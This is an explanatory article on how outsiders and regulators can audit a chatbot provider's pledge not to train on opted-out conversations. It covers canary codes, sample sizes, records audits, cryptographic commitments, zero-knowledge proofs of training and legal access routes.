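Steinke and colleagues train the model only once, but with many canaries, and toss a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it. They then score all the canaries, guess that the highest-scoring ones were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest. Differential privacy expresses its limit on each example's influence as a number called ε. In its simplest form, it implies that each guess is correct with a probability of at most

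e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

For ε = 1, the limit on an auditor's expected accuracy is 73%. If the provider trained on none of the conversations, the conversations had no influence on the model, so ε is 0 and the limit is 50%. An auditor who makes 100 guesses would then have a probability of only 0.0009 of getting 66 or more right.

The canaries share one model, so their scores are not independent. If the model happens to assign higher probability to numbers that start with 7, many canaries' scores will shift together. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) criticised earlier audits for assuming independence without a rigorous justification. Steinke and colleagues showed that the scores don't need to be independent, because the coin tosses are. If the model has no information about the tosses, someone who knew the whole model and the results of all but one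 toss would still have a 50% chance of guessing the remaining one.

The same reasoning applies to codes ranked against decoys. If the provider trained on none of the conversations, the number of hits behaves at worst like the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed 1% of the time. This requires each code to be drawn independently. If 300 users all plant the same code, the audit has made only one draw.

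*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a related design in which the auditor divides the canaries into sets of K, plants one from each set and guesses which one was planted. A four-digit code and its decoys form such a set, with K equal to 10,000. Each planted canary can provide stronger evidence when the sets are larger. With pairs, an auditor needs at least ten correct guesses in a row to bring the probability of a chance result below 0.001, whereas a single code that ranks first among 10,000 brings it to 0.0001.

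Dependence between canaries can still make training harder to detect. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett call this interference in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025). In their extreme example, an algorithm outputs only whether the number of ones in its input is odd or even. Someone who knew all the inputs except one could work out the remaining one from the output, but an auditor who knows none of them can only guess.

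A milder effect could occur in a language model if hundreds of users plant the same locker sentence with different codes, because training on one code makes the others less likely to follow the sentence. Giving each canary its own sentence should reduce this effect. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) selects canaries with influence functions, which estimate how training on one example changes the model's behaviour on another. This method requires a level of access to the model that an outsider normally lacks.

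Keinan and colleagues describe two other weaknesses, both of which have counterparts among chatbot providers. One of their algorithms picks a single person's record at random and publishes it. Most of the auditor's guesses concern people whose records were not published, so the overall score is close to chance. A fault that exposed one account in a thousand would be similarly hard to find by counting correct guesses, though a single match on a twelve-digit code could still reveal it.

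Their other algorithm publishes everything with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing, so an audit of one run will probably detect nothing. Similarly, a provider whose opt-out filter failed during one training run in ten would probably pass an audit of a single model. Auditors should therefore test several releases, with fresh canaries for each.

### How many canaries?

Suppose the auditors want at most a 0.1% chance of accusing an innocent provider and an 80% chance of detecting a guilty one. They count hits at an FPR of 1% per canary. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives an approximate formula for the number of canaries to plant:

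n = ( ( z₁ √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) ) / (p − p₀) )²

Here p₀ is the hit rate without training, 0.01, and p is the hit rate with training. The constants are z₁ = 0.84 for the 80% power and z₂ = 3.09 for the 0.1% error rate. With a TPR of 4.2%,

n = ( (0.84 × 0.2006 + 3.09 × 0.0995) / 0.032 )² ≈ 222

The formula replaces the binomial distribution, which describes the number of hits exactly, with a bell curve. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for animal disease research, advises using the exact method unless n × p₀ is above about 5, and here it is only 2.2. With 222 canaries, the auditors would need at least nine hits to keep the error rate below 0.1%, and the exact chance of getting them is 59%, not 80%. To reach 80%, they need 297 canaries and a threshold of ten hits.

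| TPR for a canary that reaches training | Survival rate | Hit rate if the provider broke its pledge | Canaries, approximate formula | Canaries, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 100% | 4.2% | 222 | 297 (10 hits) |
| 49.6% | 100% | 49.6% | 3 | 5 (2 hits) |
| 49.6% | 1% | 1.486% | about 7,100 | about 7,700 (106 hits) |

The 49.6% is the TPR of Panda and colleagues' best canaries. If only 1% of the canaries reach the training run, the expected hit rate is

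0.01 × 49.6% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.486%

Among 7,700 canaries, about 77 hits would occur by chance, and training would add only about 37. For the weaker canaries, which have a true positive rate of 4.2%, an audit would need about 1.5 million canaries if the survival rate were 1%.

A stricter threshold for each canary can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a hit now requires the code to rank first among 10,000 candidates, and only 20% of the canaries that reach training do so. With the same 1% survival rate and a threshold of four hits, about 2,600 canaries would be enough. The test misses more of the trained canaries, but chance now produces only about a quarter of a hit on average. Auditors who expect heavy filtering should therefore use long candidate lists and strict thresholds.

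Even these numbers may be optimistic. Panda and colleagues put 1,000 canaries into a fine-tuning dataset of about 36 million tokens and could read the model's log-probabilities. A commercial training run may be far larger, and a user may see only the model's text output.

An overall error rate of 0.1% is much stricter than the 5% many scientific studies accept, but it makes a positive result more convincing when a violation is unlikely to begin with. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the provider broke its pledge. With 80% power, a positive audit at the 5% level raises that chance to only 14%, while one at the 0.1% level raises it to 89%. If a second team independently got the same result, the probability would be above 99.9%, provided the two audits had no flaw in common.

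### When nothing turns up

Drug researchers face a similar problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the rule of three, which they use in such cases. If none of n patients has the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

An audit needs one more factor, because it may fail to detect training that did take place. Let s be the share of planted conversations that the provider trained on, and d the chance of detecting each of those. The probability of finding nothing is (1 − sd)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

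s = 3 / (nd)

If none of 300 canaries is detected and d is 50%, the provider could still have trained on up to 2% of the planted conversations. Halving d to 25% raises the limit to 4%.

A result of "none detected" requires a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, an innocent provider would get about three hits among 300 canaries by chance, and would rarely get none. If the auditors saw exactly three hits, they could subtract the expected false ones, but the limit would rise from 2% to about 3%.

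A limit of 2% is also less reassuring than it sounds. A provider might ignore every opt-out and still train on only 1% of all conversations because it doesn't need more. With 300 canaries and a d of 50%, the audit would miss this about 22% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 6,000 canaries.

The number of accounts matters too, because faults in an opt-out system may affect whole accounts, for example when an app update resets the setting. If 300 canaries come from only ten accounts, the audit can't rule out a fault that affects a quarter of accounts, even if it would detect the fault in any affected account it tested.

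The main difficulty is that nobody outside the company knows d. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns against concluding that a drug is safe because no adverse events were found, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. An audit can use the opted-in accounts to answer that question.

Suppose 30 of 300 opted-in canaries produce hits at a strict threshold, and none of 300 opted-out canaries do. The opted-in hit rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%, and the upper limit for the opted-out rate is 1%. Even if the opted-in rate was really 7%, an opted-out canary was at most about a seventh as likely as an opted-in one to produce a hit. The auditors don't need to know how many chats the provider sampled or what its filters removed, since the same steps presumably applied to both groups.

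Such a result would be strong evidence that the provider does not ignore the setting altogether, but it would not be strong evidence against a filter that lets through one opted-out chat in twenty. If the opted-in accounts also produced no hits, the audit would show almost nothing.

The comparison could also mislead if opted-out conversations reached training by a different route. A provider might use opted-in chats for supervised fine-tuning and, by mistake, use opted-out ones to train a reward model. The control would show that the test can detect the first use, but the violation would be the second, which is much harder to detect. If the audit tests a pledge to business customers, consumer accounts are a poor control for the same reason. Business accounts that have agreed to share data would be better.

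### Supplying one percent of the data

Behavioural canaries, which try to teach the model a habit through feedback, need a larger share of the data. In the Google study, the signal was clear when canaries made up 1% of the examples and nearly vanished at 0.1%. *Behavioral Canaries* argues that a determined auditor could reach 1%, because datasets for reinforcement learning are small. It cites about 31,000 records for OpenAI's InstructGPT and 144,000 for a later project, so 1% would be about 310 or 1,440 records.

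But InstructGPT is an old example. According to Ouyang and colleagues, its 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts came only from API customers, at a time when few people used such models. If a provider now trained on 100 million conversations, 1% would be a million. These figures also include only canaries that survive filtering. If 1% survived, the auditors would have to plant 31,000 conversations to get 310 (1%) into a dataset the size of InstructGPT's, and 100 million to get a million into the larger one.

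Some companies already train on user feedback at a far larger scale than InstructGPT. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding tool Cursor collected billions of tokens of user interactions, turned users' reactions into rewards and updated its model in about five hours. If an interaction averages 10,000 tokens, each billion tokens contains 100,000 interactions. For canaries to make up 1% of these, an auditor would need to supply 1,000 per billion tokens in every training cycle. The model might also change several times while the auditor was testing it.

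This would matter less if the number of canaries determined the signal instead of their share, but that remains untested for reinforcement learning.

### Testing a live service

Planting 300 sentences takes little work, but testing them may take many requests. Suppose the auditors score 300 planted and 300 held-back codes. Using log-probabilities takes 1,111 requests per four-digit code, or about 670,000 in total. Using text alone, at 3,000 replies per code, takes 1.8 million. A multiple-choice test with 20 reshuffled questions per code takes only 12,000, but nobody has shown that it can detect a planted code.

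*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) ran automated tests on live chatbots at no more than 150 queries every three hours, with a two-hour pause whenever it hit a provider's limit. At that pace, one account could finish the multiple-choice test in about ten days, but collecting 1.8 million replies would take more than four years.

Testing is usually faster through an API, but as that paper's title indicates, results from an API may not apply to the chatbot. For an audit, this is a problem only when a code doesn't turn up in the API model, because the chatbot may still have learned it. If the code does turn up, somebody trained the API model on it, whichever model the chatbot runs on.

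The paper also warns that terms of service may restrict browser automation even for research, so other researchers could face legal or practical barriers. A provider that finds that an audit breaks its terms can suspend the accounts before it releases its next model. Auditors should therefore recruit more accounts than the calculation requires and decide in advance how to count any they lose.

Coordinated accounts are also easy to spot. If hundreds of new accounts each send one odd sentence and then fall silent, an honest provider might discard them all as spam. The opted-in canaries would disappear too, so auditors would see from the positive control that the audit had failed. A dishonest provider could recognise the auditors' accounts, remove only the opted-out ones from training, and continue to train on other people's opted-out chats. The audit would then look like strong evidence that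 the provider had kept its pledge.

The best defence is probably to recruit people who already use the service and have each of them place a canary in the middle of an ordinary conversation. They should test the codes from separate accounts after the model's release, when it is too late to remove the canaries from its training data. This makes the audit harder to recognise, but it also takes longer to organise. At one canary each, the audit that needs 7,700 planted canaries would need 7,700 volunteers who follow the instructions exactly, plus those in the control and held-back groups.

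### Field audits so far

Nobody appears to have published a field audit that tests whether a deployed commercial chatbot was trained on its users' conversations. *Behavioral Canaries* comes closest in purpose, but describes itself as a controlled feasibility study. The researchers trained all the models themselves and did not test how a provider's filtering, or dilution in a much larger dataset, would affect the signal.

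Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most similar experiment on real services, in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, to find out which web scrapers (programs that collect pages automatically) supply information to which chatbots. They set up 20 websites, each with ten blanks for details such as a person's home town, and filled the blanks with a different random set of values for each scraper that visited. Then they asked 18 commercial chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeatedly gave values that only one scraper had received, that scraper was probably its source.

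The method identified several scrapers the companies had not disclosed. It also showed that chatbots could return details from a site after its owner had taken it offline, because a search engine or the provider had kept a copy.

This experiment shows that outsiders can trace random values through commercial systems using only text replies. But the chatbots looked up the values and had them in their input when they answered, so no model needed to memorise anything. An audit of training has to rule out this kind of retrieval and detect a much weaker signal.

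Other field studies address related questions. Rosenblat and colleagues tested whether commercial models had been trained on paywalled books, without using planted codes. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) measured what chatbot websites reveal to outside tracking companies, and found that private modes substantially reduce this tracking. The study covers data leaving the user's browser, not what the provider later does with the conversation.

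Regulators have also investigated training practices, but with different evidence. In an investigation of OpenAI, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partner agencies relied in particular on interviews with the company's employees and written statements submitted through its lawyers. This evidence included the results of OpenAI's own evaluations of its privacy measures.

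## What can be checked with access to the provider's records?

Outside tests can't certify that a provider kept its pledge not to train on users' conversations, because a conversation may go into training without leaving a detectable trace in the model. A provider could also weaken the trace to hide its training. An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the conversation, whether or not the model memorised it.

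Access to records also helps when near-copies could mislead an outside test. In such cases, Liu and colleagues recommend looking for proof in the training set itself, signed manifests (lists of the training set's contents that nobody can alter unnoticed), or system access logs.

### Tracing conversations through the pipeline

No source sets out a records audit for chatbot opt-outs, so this procedure is an inference from the way conversations reach a model.

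The auditors first need a list of every dataset made from conversations, including the data for reward models and any synthetic text that a model produced by rewriting chats. The provider's list may be incomplete, so the auditors compare it with the logs of the training jobs, which should record the files each job read.

Next, the auditors draw a random sample of conversations that the pledge covers. For each one, they look up the training setting at the time, any ratings and any administrator's consent. They follow the conversation through selection and filtering to see where it dropped out. A full history of the setting would also show whether the user or an app update had switched training back on, which was unclear from the forum complaints of September 2026.

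The auditors should also work backwards, from random training examples to the accounts they came from. This finds large violations quickly. If a fifth of the examples came from opted-out accounts, a random sample of 14 examples would include at least one from such an account about 95% of the time. But OpenAI says it removes account details before training, so the auditors might have to match each sampled example's text against the chat logs. Alternatively, the provider could store an encrypted conversation number with each example and give the key to an independent party.

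Auditors can also plant conversations containing a code in ordinary accounts before the provider knows about the audit, then search the training sets for them. They should search for the surrounding words as well as the code, because a privacy filter may have replaced the code with a placeholder. If they plant some of the conversations with training switched on, they can also measure what share of those reaches the training sets, which outsiders can only guess.

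Finally, the auditors test the software that excludes and deletes conversations. They create test accounts for edge cases, such as a user who opts out halfway through a chat, resubscribes after a lapse or deletes a conversation that is already in a dataset. They run the data from these accounts through a copy of the pipeline and check which conversations remain in the output. They also need the software's version history, since the current version may not be the one used to build last year's training set.

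### Errors and trust

Auditors with access to the provider's records make far fewer statistical errors than outside testers. If they find a planted twelve-digit code in a training file, it is practically impossible that the match is a coincidence. They can still wrongly attribute ordinary text to a user, because another user may have typed the same request. They can also mistake a file that the provider prepared but never used for one used in training, though the job logs should show which files were used.

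The audit is also much less likely to miss a violation. If a provider ignores every opt-out but trains on only 1% of conversations, tracing 300 opted-out conversations would miss the violation about 5% of the time, compared with 22% for the outside audit with 300 canaries. To catch a fault that affects one account in a thousand, software could compare every opted-out conversation, rather than a sample, with the training data.

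A records audit depends on the provider's honesty, because the auditor sees the files that the provider produces. A user who draws a random code and finds it in a model, by contrast, doesn't have to trust the provider. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that it is very difficult to verify that a developer has reported all its training data unless the verifier knows which texts to test for.

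Auditors can use planted conversations to check the provider's disclosure against an outside test of the model. If the model clearly favours a planted code that appears in none of the disclosed datasets, the disclosure is probably incomplete.

### Fixing the records in advance

A provider could also edit its records before the auditors arrive, unless it has already published a cryptographic commitment to them. The commitment fixes the data, much as a published hash fixes a user's canary. The provider can later reveal chosen parts of the data and prove that they match the commitment (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

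A Merkle tree is a common way to prove that a conversation is in a training set. The provider hashes every conversation in the set, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that one conversation is among a billion, the provider reveals that conversation and the roughly 30 hashes needed to recompute the root.

Proving that a conversation is absent requires a different structure, such as a sparse Merkle tree. Each record's hash determines its position in the tree, so the provider can prove absence by revealing that the record isn't at that position. *CoSMeTIC* (2026) applies this to clinical research and gives an example in which a person can verify whether a study of Huntington's disease used their data. For chats, the drawback is that the proof shows only that the exact text is absent, because changing a single comma changes the hash and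 therefore the position.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a scheme for deleted records that takes less work. The trainer keeps one list of hashes for training data and another for deleted data. When someone asks for deletion, the trainer moves the record's hash to the deletion list, retrains the model and proves that the new model matches the shortened training list. The trainer then proves that the record is on the deletion list, which is much less work than proving its absence from the far longer training list. Being on the deletion list shows that a record is absent from the training list only if no record can be on both. The scheme would save less work for opt-outs than for deletions, because a provider with many opted-out users would have a very long exclusion list.

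### Training witnesses

A commitment to a dataset doesn't prove that the provider trained on exactly that dataset. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this with a record that the trainer can only add to. For each model update, the record stores fingerprints of the weights before and after, and of the data used. A random draw, made only after the fingerprints are recorded, determines whether the system replays the update to check that the declared data produces the declared change. The trainer therefore can't cheat only on the updates that will escape the check.

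A verifier can search the record to see whether a text was in the training data. If a provider's opt-out filter failed by accident, the provider would have declared the opted-out conversations with the rest of its data, and a search would find them. If the provider trained on them secretly, the verifier would have to detect it by replaying updates. A verifier who replayed 1% of updates, as in most of Liu and Sharma's tests, would miss a single falsified update 99% of the time, but would miss all of 300 falsified updates only about 5% of the time.

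Certifying that a text was absent from the training data requires at least the model's weights, which the provider would have to hand over. Liu and Sharma state that their method protects against a false claim to have withheld a sample only if the verifier has both the model and the training data. Their table of disclosure settings, however, indicates that the finished model is enough to check that a test question was not in the training data. An appointed auditor could run this check on a commercial chatbot, but an ordinary user couldn't.

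The system slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%. The fast version relies on a disguised program that runs alongside the training and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate or alter the program, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is a large AI company with a reason to cheat.

The search also requires an exact match over a fixed number of consecutive tokens (32 in the example code). The locker sentence is too short to find on its own, but the rest of the chat would probably be long enough.

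### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A provider may not want to show anyone its data or weights. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), Tan, Gascón and colleagues describe proofs that a model was trained correctly on a dataset the provider has committed to, without revealing anything else about the model or the data.

The prover turns the training computation into a very large set of equations. It then convinces the verifier that it knows values for the intermediate steps that satisfy every equation, without revealing those values. In one widely used method, the verifier sends random challenges, and a prover making a false claim will almost certainly fail to answer them.

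Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days on one processor. Because the proof must cover every intermediate value, proving a single step for a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. This fits on one processor only because the system works through the model layer by layer.

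*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that commits to a manifest of data sources, licences and preprocessing, and proves that training followed quotas for each kind of data. The paper reports 17 to 31 seconds per step. A provider could set the quota for opted-out conversations to zero, but the proof would be only as reliable as the labels that mark conversations as opted out.

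Proofs that require less computation also establish less. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) ties a model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step. The method is meant to show that the model could not have reached its final state without the claimed data. But a provider that has pledged not to train on users' conversations has to show that the model did not also learn from other data.

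Zero-knowledge proofs of training exist only as a design for the largest models. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), existing systems handle models of up to about 13 billion weights and prove only inference or LoRA fine-tuning. In the proposed design, the provider commits to its data and starting weights, an auditor installs devices that record the traffic between the machines, and the provider proves randomly chosen parts of the computation. The paper estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights and that a working prototype is about three years away. The design covers pretraining but not reinforcement learning, which is one of the most likely uses for chats.

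| Method | What it checks | Largest model shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Recorded updates, with a random sample replayed | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more training time |
| VeriLoRA, as reported by Xia and colleagues | Each fine-tuning step on committed data | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on a committed manifest | Not reported by Xia and colleagues | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
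| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Random parts of a full pretraining run | Not built | Estimated 2% to 10% |

A different kind of proof could strengthen the outside tests. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses any texts, then proves the model's loss on those texts without revealing the weights. This would give auditors trustworthy scores for canaries and decoys even when the model's interface hides its log-probabilities, though it would not directly show what data the model was trained on.

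For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens. If each code needs one proof, scoring 100 codes would take under four hours, and scoring 10,000 would take about 15 days.

Trusted hardware is a much faster alternative. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a chip that can certify which program it ran, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). But the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Akgül and colleagues add that such hardware can't by itself resolve a dispute about which data the trainer used.

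### What a proof about the dataset leaves out

All these proofs of training start from the data the provider committed to, and an opted-out chat may have entered that data in another form. Suppose the provider has a model rewrite the chat about the climbing gym as a story about a forgetful swimmer, and adds only the story to the training set. An exact search for the original chat would find nothing, and the provider could give valid proofs that the chat is absent and that the chatbot trained only on the committed data. Both proofs can also be valid if the provider uses the chat to train a reward model and the commitment covers only the chatbot's own training.

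The provider could close part of this gap by committing to the chat logs as well. Every day, it could publish the root of a Merkle tree containing each conversation and its training setting, and give users a receipt for their own entries. Users could check that their opt-out was recorded, and the provider couldn't change the setting afterwards. The provider would then have to prove that only eligible entries went into the software that selects and rewrites conversations. This scheme is an inference from how commitments work, and nobody appears to have built one for a chatbot.

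A human auditor with full access can read the rewriting software and see which chats it took as input. They would still have to trust that the provider had shown them everything.

### Who could demand access?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask whether a company is processing their personal data and obtain a copy. A provider that has removed account details may reply that it can't tell which training examples came from the user. The GDPR allows this reply unless the user supplies information that identifies their data. A canary might count as such information, since the provider could search for a twelve-digit code without knowing whose account it came from. This argument appears to be untested, and the user would have to trust the provider's answer.

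California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act require companies to summarize their training data. These summaries can show that a dataset contains personal information, but not whether it contains a particular chat. Shen and colleagues conclude that users would need membership access, which is a yes-or-no answer about whether a given text is in the data. They also conclude that no current policy requires it. Someone with access to the data would also have to check the answers.

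Letting anyone check whether a text was in the training data would create a privacy risk, because a stranger could submit all 10,000 versions of the locker sentence and see which one was there. Providers would have to let users check only their own conversations.

Data-protection authorities in the EU can demand access to personal data and to the premises and equipment a company uses to process it, which would be enough for a full records audit. They may choose a less thorough investigation, as the Canadian investigators did by relying mainly on interviews and written statements from OpenAI.

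In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in January 2024 that companies offering models as a service may be liable if they break a promise not to train on customers' data, "be it directly or through workarounds". Rewriting an opted-out chat before training on it sounds like a workaround, although the FTC didn't mention this case in its warning. In guidance quoted on JD Supra, the FTC also said that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using data for AI training and tell consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

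The FTC also wants companies to delete models they trained on unlawfully obtained data, as The Decoder reported. In 2021, it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts.

A court can order a provider to disclose evidence in a lawsuit, and Shen and colleagues mention a US case in which data owners were able to inspect training data. A user would normally need a plausible claim first. A canary that ranked first among 10,000 codes, in a test the user had committed to in advance, might be enough to justify a search of the training data, even if it didn't prove the whole case.

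Some outsiders already work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations mainly study how models behave and whether they are dangerous, rather than trace opted-out chats. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, so they could audit its no-training pledge only if that scope included the company's use of customer data.
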